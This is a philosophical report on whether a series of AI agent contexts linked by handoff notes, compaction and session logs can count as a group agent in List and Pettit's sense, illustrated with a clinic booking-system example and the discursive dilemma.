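# Can a chain of AI agent contexts be a group agent over time?

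## What are a chain of AI contexts and a group agent?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Companies now run these models as AI agents, which work on a task for hours or days by issuing commands, editing files and looking things up. A long task can outgrow what a model can take in at one time, so software divides the work into a series of runs, and each new run starts from the notes and files that earlier runs left. Philosophers have long studied something similar in groups of people. A court or a company seems to hold views and pursue aims for decades while its members come and go, and several philosophers argue that such a body can itself be an agent, which they call a group agent. Their accounts give us a way to ask whether a series of runs can be an agent too.

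### Contexts, chains and the record

A *context* is one bounded run of a language model. During that run, the only text the model can use is its instructions, the task, the results of any commands, and what it has written so far. Engineers measure this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each model has a maximum, called its context window. An academic paper is roughly 10,000 tokens, so thirty papers would not fit in a window of 200,000.

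Nothing that happens in a context stays in the model afterwards. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and ordinary use does not change them. Natangelo (2025), who devised a test of whether an AI system remains the same conversational partner over time, describes each run as rebuilding its context from scratch. People who chat with a model rarely notice this, because the software sends the earlier conversation along with each new message. *Position* (2025), a paper that warns against treating language model agents as normal agents, points out that how well the system seems to persist therefore depends on how the history is kept. If the history omits or alters an earlier decision, the next run may drop or reverse it.

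The *record* is everything that outlasts a context and that later contexts can read, such as notes, logs, files and task lists. A *chain* is a series of contexts that work on one continuing task, each starting from what earlier ones left. *Enabling Long-Horizon Systems Research* (2026) describes an example. Glia, an AI system that designs computer systems through research, began losing track of why it had made earlier attempts well before its context filled up and it had to stop. Its successor, Engram, carries the findings forward across many agents, so the research continues after each agent stops.

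Engineers have two common ways to continue work when a context window fills. In a *context reset*, the software clears the window and starts a fresh context from a *handoff note*, in which the old context describes the state of the work and the next steps. In *compaction*, the software replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary, and the same context continues with a shorter history. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has used both in systems that write whole applications. One of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended to wrap up work early as it approached what it took to be its limit. Resets became essential because they fixed this problem and compaction did not. The later Claude Opus 4.5 largely didn't have the problem, so the engineers stopped using resets and ran each build as one long session with compaction.

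Anthropic's engineers speak of the "same agent" after compaction and of the "next agent" after a reset. This wording is sensible for software, but it is weak evidence about how many agents there are. After either operation, the model works from a shortened text, and a decision missing from that text cannot guide the next step unless the model looks it up. The same job might also run as a dozen contexts with Sonnet 4.5 and as a single compacted context with its successor, and it would be odd if the number of agents depended on that difference between models.

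### A harness that can crash

The clearest example of this arrangement is Managed Agents, a hosted service described in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*. The service separates the session, the harness and the sandbox. The session is an append-only log of everything that has happened, so software can add events but cannot rewrite old ones. The harness is the ordinary program that calls Claude, supplies it with text and carries out its tool calls, which are requests to run a command or fetch a file. The sandbox is the environment in which code runs and files change. An earlier version kept all three in one container, a sealed-off software environment on a server, so the session was lost when the container failed.

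In the current design, the log sits outside the harness, so nothing in the harness has to survive a crash. While the loop runs, the harness writes each event to the log. If the harness fails, the service starts a new one with the command `wake(sessionId)`. The new harness fetches the log with `getSession(id)` and resumes from the last event.

Suppose Claude is building a booking system for a clinic. On the first day, it decides to store all appointment times in universal time, and the log records this decision as event 40. On the third day, the harness crashes at event 900. A new harness starts, reads the log and assembles a text for Claude, which continues the work. All that remains of the run that made the decision is its traces in the record, and event 40 can affect the next step only if its content reaches the new text, either directly or through a file that reflects it.

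The harness and Claude determine which parts of the log enter a context. Claude can retrieve parts of the log, such as the events just before a particular moment, and the harness can reorganise them before passing them to Claude. Anthropic's engineers built the service this way because summarising and trimming force irreversible choices about what to keep, and it is hard to know in advance which tokens a later step will need. So the decision about universal time can always be recovered from the log, but the context working on event 901 may not contain it.

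In older designs for artificial agents, such as the belief-desire-intention agent, a belief and the intention it bears on are available at the same moment. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) explains that this kind of agent keeps its beliefs, desires and intentions in permanent stores, which the program consults together whenever it acts. In a chain of contexts, somebody has to arrange for the belief and the intention to be available together.

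### What makes a group an agent

The philosopher Philip Pettit, who developed the theory of group agency with Christian List, starts by distinguishing groups from mere collections. On his definition, a collection of individuals is a group if it can keep its identity over time when its members change. A university is a group because it stays the same university as its students and staff turn over. The people in a railway carriage are a mere collection, since a different collection remains when one of them gets off.

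Pettit's definition does not specify how fast a group's members may change. In human groups, old members nearly always overlap with new ones and train them. A chain replaces all its members at every reset. If contexts can be members at all, the definition allows this, provided that something other than the members makes it the same group from one day to the next. In Managed Agents, the obvious candidate is the session log. However, Pettit had people in mind, and the extension to contexts is an inference from his definition.

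Plenty of groups are not agents. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, excludes the pedestrians who happen to be on a street, and he also excludes striking workers and villagers who cooperate on some public good, because there the individuals remain the ones who act. For List an intentional agent is an entity that meets at least three conditions:

- It has representational states, which encode how things are (its "beliefs").
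- It has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be (its "desires" or "goals").
- It can act on its environment on the basis of these states.

A very simple system can meet the conditions for agency. List and Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011) introduces agency with a small robot on a table top that holds several cylinders. The robot has wheels, arms and some means of scanning the table. When a cylinder is lying on its side, the robot rolls over and sets it upright. The robot is a simple agent because it registers where the cylinders are, has the goal that they stand upright, and moves accordingly. The conditions concern what the robot's states do, not what the robot is made of or how long its parts last. If a mechanic replaced the processor between one cylinder and the next, and the stored positions and the goal carried over, the conditions would give no reason to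 say that the agent had ceased to exist. List and Pettit separately set standards of rationality for how reliably the states must fit the facts and one another.

Talk of what Microsoft intends might be shorthand for what its managers intend, so we need a reason to believe that the company itself has such states. List argues that economists and political scientists cannot make sense of what firms and states do without treating them as agents. If science needs a property to explain an entity's behaviour, that is a provisional reason to think that the entity has the property, so there is provisional reason to think that some groups are agents. For the clinic's booking system, the argument would be that the work on the third day makes sense only in light of a decision that no present context made. A sceptic can reply that the present context has read event 40, and that this reading explains what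 it does. The argument supports treating the chain as an agent only if some of the chain's behaviour can't be explained in that way.

### How procedures fix what a group thinks

A group's organisational structure, rather than a brain, determines which events among its members count as the group making up its mind. For example, a hospital committee of seven might have a rule that a motion passed by a majority stands as policy until a later vote repeals it. If four members vote to require two signatures for a dangerous drug, the committee holds that two signatures are necessary, even if the other three think the rule is silly. It would still hold this if all seven retired, because under its procedure the policy depends on the vote and the minutes, not on anyone's present opinion.

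Procedures fix a group's attitudes in the sense that the group's structure and its members' attitudes together determine what the group thinks. The group's view on a question can still differ from what most members think. List notes that in extreme cases, no member shares the group's view.

Some AI systems already keep something close to the minutes. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes language agents, which have files that record beliefs, desires and plans in ordinary sentences. The harness, the program around the model, gives those sentences their role by specifying how the model processes them in deciding what to do. The paper's example is a simulated town called Smallville, where each character's observations and plans go into a "memory stream" that shapes its later behaviour. A line in a file that reads "store times in universal time" is only text until the harness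 regularly puts it before new contexts and they act on it. It then becomes a *commitment*, a judgment or intention that the chain has adopted and that bears on its later decisions.

List compares whole groups with whole AI systems. He suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on social rather than electronic hardware, and adds that new technologies may blur the line. He also notes that people make up a group agent, whereas they typically only design an AI system and set it going. A chain complicates this distinction because its contexts relate to it much as employees relate to a firm, in that the chain does nothing unless some context does something. The chain is electronic like List's robots, but its structure resembles that of his corporations. This comparison also goes beyond List, who does not look for members inside an AI system.

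### The question

The agent in this set-up might be the single context, the model or the chain. The single context does all the reading and deciding but is gone by the next day. The model lasts, but it handles many unrelated tasks at once and keeps no record of the clinic. The chain has the decision about universal time in its record and can act only through contexts. The hardware is a poor candidate, since even one conversation can move between many chips.

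In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher Chalmers concludes that we talk to a virtual entity tied to a conversation's memory thread, rather than to the model or the hardware. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes his thread as a sequence of instances, each of which takes over the conversational context from the one before. Such a thread is nearly a chain of contexts, though the paper itself favors the individual instance over the thread. In contrast, the engineering paper *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) locates the agent in durable identity, memory and code, and allows the model and the harness to change.

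This report asks whether the chain can be a rational agent if each context in it is temporary. Being an agent would not imply that the chain is conscious. The robot with the cylinders counts as an agent, and we need not suppose that it feels anything. List treats conscious AI as a separate and very hypothetical matter. Being an agent also would not make the chain a person that has rights or can be blamed, since List treats moral agency as more demanding than intentional agency.

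In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) count several AI agents as one when treating their joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what they do. Their example is a learning system in which an actor chooses whatever a critic rates highly, and the critic aims only to predict rewards accurately. Neither part aims at the reward, but the pair behaves as if it did. List would take this predictive success as evidence of agency, but he holds that agency itself consists in meeting his three conditions.

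In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) count AIs by their goals to decide which one the law should hold to account. They would have the law treat twins as a single agent if neither cares which of them gets her way, so long as one does. By that test the contexts of a chain might well count as one agent, though most of the article's own cases are swarms of copies that work side by side. A remark in the discussion of *The Pando Problem*, an online essay on AI individuality, is closer to the case of a chain. It suggests that the parts of an agent system jointly create a self by leaving notes for the future. No published work appears to apply the theory of group agency to successive contexts, so applying any claim about committees and firms to a chain is an inference, and it is only as strong as the resemblance between them in the relevant respect.

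## What must a group do to count as one agent over time?

The conditions for group agency are easier to judge against a single case. Suppose the clinic now has its booking system, and a chain of thirty contexts maintains it, one a day, with a context reset after each. The chain's record is a log, the program's code, a task list and the latest handoff note. The harness starts each context with the handoff note and a short file of rules, and the context can look up anything else in the record.

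Context 1 confirms the rule that the system stores appointment times in universal time. In context 3, the clinic's manager mentions that her payroll program reads the weekly export file, and the context promises her a week's notice before any change to the file's format. In context 20, she asks for faster exports, and the quickest solution would rename two columns.

### Three standards of rationality

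List's three conditions express what *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) calls a functional conception of agency. A system could meet them badly, so List and Pettit's *Group Agency* also sets standards of rationality, which a group should meet as far as possible:

- **Attitude to evidence.** Beliefs should follow the evidence. If the hospital committee lists a drug as safe and a trial then shows that it causes seizures, the committee should take it off the list.
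- **Attitude to attitude.** Beliefs and intentions should fit together. The committee should not hold that every dangerous drug needs two signatures, that morphine is dangerous, and that morphine needs only one.
- **Attitude to action.** The group should do what its attitudes require. If the policy is two signatures, the hospital's pharmacy should turn away a morphine prescription with one.

The clinic's chain could meet or miss each standard in ordinary maintenance work.

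| Standard | The chain passes if | The chain fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to evidence | A patient reports in context 12 that her appointment moved by an hour when the clocks changed. The context finds the fault and corrects the note that listed time conversion as working. | Context 12 moves her appointment back and leaves the note alone, so context 13 builds on the faulty conversion. |
| Attitude to attitude | Context 15 finds that the plan for text reminders assumes local time, and changes either the plan or the rule. | The plan and the rule both stay in force, and some contexts follow one while some follow the other. |
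| Attitude to action | Context 18 adds a second clinic and stores its appointments in universal time. | The rule stays in the file, and the new code stores local time. |

Context 13 acts reasonably when it trusts a note that lists time conversion as working. But the standards apply to the chain, which can fail to meet one even when the context at work does its own job well.

A single lapse would not disqualify the chain as an agent. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) notes that the table-top robot may misjudge a bottle's position in poor light or knock one off the table. It is still an agent if it forms its beliefs and pursues its goal reliably in normal circumstances.

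### Why thirty good days are not enough

Agency in Pettit's sense requires that a system would still pursue its goals if circumstances were different, within some reasonable range. He thinks it implausible to call a sunflower an agent, even though it turns to face the sun all day and rarely fails, because the only variation it copes with is the angle of the sun. The robot adjusts its movements to bottles and cups of different sizes, at different distances and in different directions.

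For groups, Pettit uses the example of strangers on a beach who see a child in trouble in the water. They act together by forming a human chain and pulling the child out. But nothing in how the group is organised determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft on the beach, or if its members had been out hiking and the child had been on a crumbling cliff. We could only guess what helpful individuals would come up with. In Pettit's phrase, the rescuers have no "plan for making plans". A company or a church has procedures that determine how it would adjust its beliefs and intentions in many situations that never arise, even if its personnel changed. It would still have been an agent if it dissolved before it ever had to adjust.

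So a clean history is neither necessary nor sufficient. Imagine two versions of the clinic's chain, both using universal time in all thirty contexts. In the first, the rule is in the file that the harness places before every context. In the second, the rule dropped out of the file after context 1, and later contexts used universal time only because the model learned in training that programmers usually do. The two chains might write identical code. But suppose the manager had asked for local time in context 9 because a regional health office required it. In the first chain, context 9 would have changed the rule and context 10 would have read the new one. In the second, context 9 would have changed only the code, and context 10, seeing a departure from normal practice with no reason given, might well have changed it back.

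The second chain looks coherent only because nothing has tested it. Its steadiness comes from running the same model thirty times. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) argues more generally that a language model can keep the same mapping from inputs to outputs without there being one agent that persists. It also warns that a system can appear continuous by retrieving notes that do not constrain its later behaviour. It challenges anyone who sees a lasting agent here to explain how corrections and priorities become durable constraints on what the system does later.

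That is a fair challenge, although the test is a conceptual framework and does not measure how chains behave. Experiments can provide part of the answer for a chain, because a chain can be rerun with one change, unlike a company's history. An engineer can copy the clinic's record as it stood after context 8, add the manager's request, and run the following contexts several times. The record constrains contexts 10 to 15 if the request changes what they do in most of the runs, but not if they drift back to universal time.

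### Goals, judgments and the choice of who acts

The rescuers lack an organisational structure. To be an agent, a group needs common goals and a way to revise them, common judgments and a way to update them, and a way to select who acts on its behalf.

The clinic's chain gets its goals from the task list, and the manager can revise them. Suppose she cancels the text reminders in context 16. If context 16 removes them from the list and context 17 doesn't build them, the chain has revised a goal. If context 17 finds the old task still open and builds the reminders, the chain had no working procedure for revision, even if context 16 understood her clearly. Judgments need similar upkeep. If contexts add to a handoff note but never remove anything, it will eventually contain both "exports work" and "exports fail on Mondays", and unless the note marks which is current, later contexts have no common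 judgment to work from.

A chain needs a way to settle which context acts for it, even when its contexts are meant to run one at a time. If a harness stalls, the service might start a second one, and the first might then recover, so that two contexts send patients the same message. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* handles this with fencing, in which the system raises a counter whenever control passes to a new run and then rejects any work that arrives under the old number. In one supervised test, a planned interruption stopped a worker partway through a task. The system recovered from its saved checkpoint, rejected a late reply from the earlier attempt and recorded the task as complete once. The method relies on cooperation, since a stray copy with its own passwords could ignore the counter. Without such an arrangement, a chain could have clear goals and judgments and still fail to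 act as one agent, because two contexts could take conflicting actions on its behalf.

### What people add to a group agent

Pettit calls the robust pursuit of goals *purposive flexibility*. It is the only one of his five elements of group agency that the robot needs. The other four are individual acquiescence, an authorised voice, a constructed voice and a capacity for commitment. They explain how people, who could each go their own way, manage to pursue goals robustly together.

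*Acquiescence* means playing the part that the group requires and accepting that other members play theirs. On Pettit's account it has to be intentional, at least in the weak sense that members foresee they are contributing to what the group does. It does not have to be voluntary. Workers who would otherwise starve still acquiesce when they take the job. Ants and bees follow more or less mechanical programs and do not acquiesce, but Pettit still counts their colonies as group agents. So a chain could still be a group agent if its contexts had no intentions of their own, though it would be more like a colony than a company.

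We can look for the behaviour that acquiescence produces. Suppose context 14 argues that the rule about universal time is pointless. If it follows the rule anyway and records its objection, it behaves like a board member who loses a vote and goes along with the result. If it works around the rule and records nothing, the chain has failed to show acquiescence.

Members also need a way to settle which goals and beliefs they will act on. Following Thomas Hobbes, Pettit begins with a group that lets one spokesperson, an *authorised voice*, decide what the group seeks and thinks. When the spokesperson of a merchants' company announces that it will trade in wool, her announcement and the members' willingness to act on it make it true that the company intends to do so.

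A handoff note can have this kind of authority over policy, but not over facts. Writing "We store times in universal time" in the note can settle what the chain intends, but writing "All tests pass" doesn't make the tests pass. Later contexts should therefore treat the note's policies as settled until somebody changes them, and be ready to check its reports. The chain fails if a later context doesn't do both.

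Pettit acknowledges that when a group has a single spokesperson, there may be no group agent, only one powerful individual who gets other people to pursue her desires according to her beliefs. The same worry applies to the clinic's chain. If the manager dictated every decision and the contexts only typed, it would be natural to call her the agent and the chain her tool.

Majority voting does not give a group a ready-made voice, because a majority can vote for views that contradict one another. Pettit concludes that a group needs a *constructed voice*. Its members might, for example, check each new vote against earlier ones and reconsider one of them when they conflict. Pettit says such a group has a mind of its own because its views can differ from the majority's.

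Contexts in the clinic's chain do not vote, but they can run a comparable check before they add a decision to the record. This requires system-level feedback, meaning access to what the chain as a whole already holds. A chain passes if a context that finds a conflict between decisions works out which one to give up and records the result. It fails if the latest context's opinion replaces whatever came before, because the chain's view would then always match its current context's view, and we could describe the chain's behaviour in terms of the individual contexts alone.

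Pettit adds a qualification that is more favorable to the second version of the chain, which had lost its rule. A group can hold beliefs that nobody has voiced if all its members share them. For example, a committee that accepts "p" and "if p, then q" need not pass a motion that q follows. In a chain, the model's training gives the contexts many such shared assumptions, and a chain that wrote all of them down would get no work done. So thirty contexts that share a habit may have something like a common background belief. But the second version has no way to change that belief when the clinic gives it a reason to.

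### Making a promise in context 3

Bare agency requires much less than this. An agent that only maintains software needs purposive flexibility and a reasonable record on the three standards. Pettit says that for a group of people, purposive flexibility, acquiescence and the two elements that concern the group's voice would strictly be enough. But he thinks a group with these will inevitably be able to commit itself as well, and will probably need to do so to deal with customers, creditors and workers.

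His account of commitment distinguishes statements by which excuses the speaker gives up. Suppose I *report* that I intend to help you move house, and then I don't come. I can say that I was wrong about my own intentions, or that I changed my mind. If I *avow* the intention, I give up the first excuse. If I *pledge* it, I give up both. A group always avows, because its voice creates its attitudes and so cannot be mistaken about them. It can also pledge its intentions, because it benefits from being trustworthy and so has a reason to stick to them. It cannot pledge a belief, because new evidence might require it to change its mind.

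Context 3 promised the manager a week's notice before any change to the export file. The chain keeps this promise if context 20 finds it and then either warns her and waits a week, or speeds up the exports without changing the columns. Context 20 may also ask her to release the chain from the promise. If it renames the columns at once and the payroll program breaks, the chain has broken its promise. The chain also fails, less obviously, if context 20 never finds the promise but happens to pick a method that leaves the columns alone. The manager would have no complaint, but the promise would have played no part in the outcome, and in other circumstances the columns would have changed.

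A company is still bound by a contract after the employee who signed it retires. Likewise, if the chain is the agent that made the promise, it should not be excused because a different context made it, though Pettit does not discuss this excuse. Pettit argues that a group is a person in Hobbes's sense partly because it presents itself as something others can rely on and owns up to failures it cannot excuse. So if the columns do change, it matters how context 21 responds to the manager's complaint. If it restored the columns and apologised for the chain's failure, it would at least treat the promise as the chain's own. Calling a group a "person" in this sense describes what it can do in its dealings with others and implies nothing about its moral status.

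A chain, though, probably can't gain the capacity to pledge as easily as Pettit thinks human groups can. A company's staff remember what they promised, and they suffer if customers stop trusting them. Context 3 ends before anyone could reward or blame it, and context 20 has no reason to protect a reputation it has never read about. The chain therefore has to record the pledge where later contexts will read it. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* makes this an explicit step, since its design does not automatically treat a transcript as memory and adds commitments to memory only under set rules. The clinic could go further and have the harness block any change to the export format until somebody confirms that the manager has received the promised notice. The manager could then rely on the chain's promise as well as on a company's, though the chain would keep it more because of the block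 than out of concern for its reputation.

The clinic must also have allowed contexts to make promises for the chain. If its rules had reserved such promises for a human supervisor, what context 3 told the manager might not have bound the chain, just as a junior clerk's remark may not bind a firm.

### Where does the chain end?

All these conditions assume that the judgments and promises belong to one thing. Enactive theories of mind, which explain minds through the activity of living bodies, turn that assumption into a demanding test. They require *individuality*, meaning that an agent must set itself apart from its surroundings through its own activity. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) gives the example of a bacterium, whose metabolism produces its parts and the membrane around them. Its metabolism also gives it norms of its own, because sugar keeps it going and some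 other chemicals break it down. It acts on those norms when it swims towards sugar.

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models are not agents by this test. People build and maintain them, their goals come from outside, and they mostly react to prompts. It is also hard to say what the system would be, since it could be the text being processed, the network that transforms it or the hardware underneath. The two grant that models with added memory, planning and tools are less reactive, because they can partly shape their next inputs. They also compare a bare model to Leonard, the amnesiac in the film *Memento*, who regains some agency by leaving himself notes and photographs. The chain lacks the single living body that carries Leonard from note to note. It has only the record and whatever starts the next context, so the comparison supports the chain's agency less than it seems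 to.

This requirement conflicts with List and Pettit's account because it would disqualify their robot too. Engineers built the robot, gave it its goal and will repair it when it breaks. Barandiaran and Almendros grant that it is hard to deny agency to systems like ChatGPT if having a mind is a matter of processing representations, and List and Pettit's functional conception is much closer to that view of the mind. So the disagreement is mainly about what agency is, and learning more about how chains work would not settle it.

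A weaker form of the requirement is only that a system's parts keep one another going, as a plant's roots and leaves do. The sun also keeps the plant going, but the plant does nothing for the sun, so the sun is not part of the plant. The clinic's chain partly meets this requirement, because each context writes notes that the next one needs, and the notes have no effect until a context reads them. The data centre is more like the sun, since it keeps the chain running but the chain does nothing to sustain it.

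Even if we don't require self-production, we need a boundary to tell what the chain believes from what it merely reads. Engineers draw it in different places. Anthropic's engineers call Claude and its harness the "brain" and treat the session log as a separate component. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* objects that pointing to a model and a harness settles only the synchronic question of what is producing the behaviour now, and not the diachronic question of what has to continue for two runs at different times to be runs of the same agent. It counts prompts, tools and policies as part of the agent's lasting code, and places the model, the harness and the chat channels outside the agent. On this view, an agent that lost every chat channel would still exist, though people couldn't reach it by chat.

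For group agency, a better test is whether something helps determine what the chain believes and intends. The handoff notes clearly do, but most of the booking system's code does not, because the chain works on it as a carmaker works on cars. Some files are both part of the agent and part of what it works on. For example, an automatic check that rejects local times is a file in the code, but it also holds the chain to a decision.

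It is harder to say whether the harness is part of the agent. Suppose it always puts open promises in front of a new context, and then an update removes that step. The entries in the record are unchanged, but the chain will now break promises that it would have kept. The rules that determine which commitments reach a context are therefore part of how the chain makes decisions, even though any program that runs them can crash and be replaced. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* could accommodate this by counting those rules among the agent's policies.

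The clinic's manager is outside the chain if she only sends requests and reports faults, as customers do. But if context 20 leaves the export columns alone only because she reminds it of the promise, the chain is relying on her memory. A test of the chain by itself would have to check whether context 20 still gives her the week's notice without a reminder from her.

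## Why can sensible contexts add up to an inconsistent chain?

Without the manager to remind it, the chain has to keep its own decisions consistent, and careful contexts may not be enough for this. Work on human committees shows that a group can contradict itself even when every member is consistent and has reasoned well. A contradiction in the chain's record may therefore not be any context's mistake.

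### A vote on a safety measure

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, describes a company that its workers own. They are deciding whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worth making if, and only if, the danger is serious (p), the measure would be effective (q) and each worker could bear the loss of pay (r). Three workers hold these views:

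| | p: serious danger | q: effective measure | r: bearable loss | p and q and r: make the sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | accepts | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| B | rejects | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| C | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Majority | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |

Each worker rejects one premise and so rejects the sacrifice, but every premise has two supporters. If the company adopts the majority view on each question, it accepts all three premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This contradiction arises without any worker making an error, because a different pair of workers supports each premise and no worker accepts all three.

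This is the *discursive dilemma*. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had already found a narrower version in courts, where a defendant is liable for breach of contract only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. Pettit calls it a dilemma because the group must either let its view on each question follow its members' views, and risk contradicting itself, or insist on consistency and sometimes overrule its members. For example, if the workers let their votes on the premises settle the matter, the company will make a sacrifice that all three oppose.

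### Why a better voting rule does not help

We might blame majority voting and look for another rule. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the trouble is much more general. They consider rules that take in the members' judgments on some connected propositions and produce the group's judgments on the same propositions. Both the members' judgments and the group's must be complete (for each proposition, they include either it or its negation), consistent, and deductively closed (they include whatever follows from them). The rule itself must meet three conditions:

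- *Universal domain*: it works for every combination of rational views that the members might hold.
- *Anonymity*: it gives no member's views special weight.
- *Systematicity*: it decides every proposition in the same way, looking only at what the members think of that proposition.

No rule meets all these requirements if the propositions include P, Q and "P and Q", together with their negations. Suppose one member accepts both P and Q, another accepts only P, and another accepts only Q. Then two members accept P, two accept Q, and two accept that P and Q are not both true. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters, so the group must accept all three claims or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "P and Q". It must then accept P, which contradicts its accepting none of the three.

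The same problem arises in larger groups. We can add members in pairs, one who accepts P and Q and one who rejects both, and the three claims will still have equal support. A group with an even number of members can split evenly on whether P and Q are both true, and the rule must then accept both answers or neither. The theorem therefore also covers rules that require a two-thirds majority. A unanimity rule avoids contradiction, but it is not complete, because the group has no view on any question its members disagree about.

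### A price freeze in January

The workers settle everything in one sitting, which a chain never does. In another of Pettit's examples, a journal's editorial committee votes on three issues over a year. In January, it votes on whether to promise subscribers a price freeze. Mid-year, it votes on whether to send papers to external reviewers and accept their verdicts. In December, it votes on whether to treat technical papers, which cost more to produce, the same as other papers. The committee can't guarantee all three, because if reviewers decide what the journal publishes and technical papers get equal treatment, it no longer controls its costs and can't be sure of holding the price.

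Suppose A and C vote for the freeze, B and C vote for external review, and A and B vote for equal treatment. Each member has supported two compatible policies and opposed the third, which is inconsistent with that pair. By the end of December, the committee has adopted all three.

The conflict is hard to find because any two of these policies are compatible. A secretary who compared the December motion with each earlier decision in turn would find nothing wrong. She would have to check it against the January and mid-year decisions together. A chain's record of forty decisions contains 780 pairs but 9,880 sets of three, and a conflict might involve four or five decisions. So a context needs to know which earlier decisions to consider together, in addition to being able to look up any of them.

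Pettit argues that never agreeing on reasons protects a group from the problem only at a single time. Many committees pass motions that members support on different grounds, and then there are no shared premises for a conclusion to contradict. But as the group's decisions accumulate, he says, it will sooner or later face a question that its earlier decisions already settle. In the clinic's chain, context 3's promise of a week's notice limits what context 20 may do to the export file, whatever context 3's reasons were. Leaving those reasons out of the record would not remove the limit, and it would make it harder for context 20 to tell how far the promise extends.

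### When nobody votes

Contexts in a chain do not vote. Each one usually works alone, and its decisions go into the record. List and Pettit's theorem does not apply to this arrangement, which meets neither anonymity nor systematicity, because one context decides the current question alone and a different context decides the next. A sceptic could object that the discursive dilemma is a problem for committees, and that a chain avoids it by giving each decision to a single context.

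Pettit describes a case that fits chains better, in which an organisation gives different questions to different subunits. One settles p, another settles q, and a third settles whether both are true. Even without any voting, the organisation can end up accepting p, accepting q and denying that both are true, because the third subunit may disagree with one of the others.

The clinic's chain could easily do this. Suppose the manager wants to move the booking system to a cheaper hosting company if, and only if, the company keeps patient data in the country, can handle Monday-morning demand and fits the budget. Contexts 22, 23 and 24 check one condition each, and each records that the company passes. The handoff note to context 25 mentions only that the manager is waiting for an answer. Context 25 does its own check, doubts that the company can handle Monday-morning demand, and records a decision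 not to move. Each context acted sensibly on the text it had, but together they left a record in which the company meets every condition for the move and the chain has decided against it.

*A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List 2007) shows that a division of labour can lead to inconsistency even when nobody is in charge of the conclusion. In its example, half of an expert committee has the final say on whether carbon emissions are above a threshold, and the other half on whether emissions above the threshold would cause global warming. The emissions experts think that emissions are above the threshold but that this won't cause warming. The climate experts think that emissions above the threshold would cause warming but that actual emissions are below it. So the committee accepts both premises, while every member rejects the conclusion that there will be warming. The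 paper's theorem generalises the example. If all the propositions at issue are connected in this way, and at least two members or subgroups each have the final say on one of them, then no procedure that allows for all consistent views can both respect what the members unanimously think and guarantee a consistent result.

This matters for a chain because its contexts share many unwritten assumptions, which on Pettit's account can count as the chain's own beliefs. Suppose context 5 decides that the booking system will store phone numbers. Context 9, which believes that the system doesn't store them, adds a rule that patients must sign a new consent form if it ever does. All thirty contexts would say, if asked, that patients don't need a new form. The two log entries are compatible with each other, but together they conflict with this unwritten assumption, so a check that compared only written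 decisions would miss the conflict.

In one way, the choice is easier for a chain than for a committee. Workers who own a company expect their votes to count, and they may resent a procedure that overrules them all. Nobody thinks context 25 is owed a vote on the hosting company. If engineers make the chain put consistency first, the main drawback is that context 25 might have been right about Monday mornings. But a chain doesn't put consistency first unless somebody arranges it. Otherwise each context records its own conclusion, so the chain's views follow its contexts' views and may contradict one another.

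### How often would it happen?

Some invented numbers show how large the risk could be. Suppose contexts 22, 23 and 24 each have a probability of 0.8 of accepting the condition they check. Context 25 judges all three conditions afresh, with the same chances, so it accepts the conjunction with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. The record can then become inconsistent in two ways:

- The earlier contexts accept every condition and context 25 rejects the conjunction, with probability 0.512 × 0.488.
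- The earlier contexts reject at least one condition and context 25 accepts the conjunction, with probability 0.488 × 0.512.

The total is 2 × 0.512 × 0.488, or about 0.50, so four contexts with fairly firm views would contradict one another about half the time. This is close to the worst case, because the risk is highest when the two possible final answers are equally likely. If each context accepted its condition with probability 0.95, the risk would be about 24%, and at 0.99 about 6%.

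The contexts in a chain don't vote, which makes contradictions more likely. *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List 2002) calculates how often majority votes conflict when a conclusion is true exactly when two premises are. There are four consistent combinations of views. If three voters are each equally likely to hold any of them, the majority contradicts itself 9.4% of the time. If each person instead answers only one question, the two people with the premises both accept them a quarter of the time. The person with the conclusion also accepts it a quarter of the time, so the answers conflict with probability 2 × ¼ × ¾, or 37.5%. On these assumptions, a group that divides its questions contradicts itself four times as often as one that votes on all of them.

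A harness could run many contexts on every question and take the majority answer, but whether this would help depends on how reliable the contexts are. List considers the case in which both premises are true and each voter judges each one independently. If voters are right about each premise more than about 71% of the time (the square root of one half), the chance of a contradiction approaches zero as the group grows. If they are right more than half the time but less than 71%, it approaches one. In that range, most voters tend to accept each premise but fewer than half tend to accept both, and this pattern is more likely to appear in the votes of a larger group.

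### What shared weights change

These calculations treat contexts as independent, but contexts that run on the same weights are not. If context 22 finds a hosting company's privacy terms acceptable, context 25 probably will too. If the four contexts agree perfectly 90% of the time and are independent the rest of the time, the chance of an inconsistency falls from about 50% to about 5%, because when they agree, context 25 gives the answer that the earlier answers imply.

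That is a big improvement, but a long task gives the chain many chances to become inconsistent. If the chain deals with twenty such sets of questions, each independent of the others, the probability of at least one inconsistency is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. To bring that down to 5%, the contexts would have to agree perfectly about 99.5% of the time. The 90% and the 0.8 are both invented, but the arithmetic shows how quickly a small rate of disagreement accumulates.

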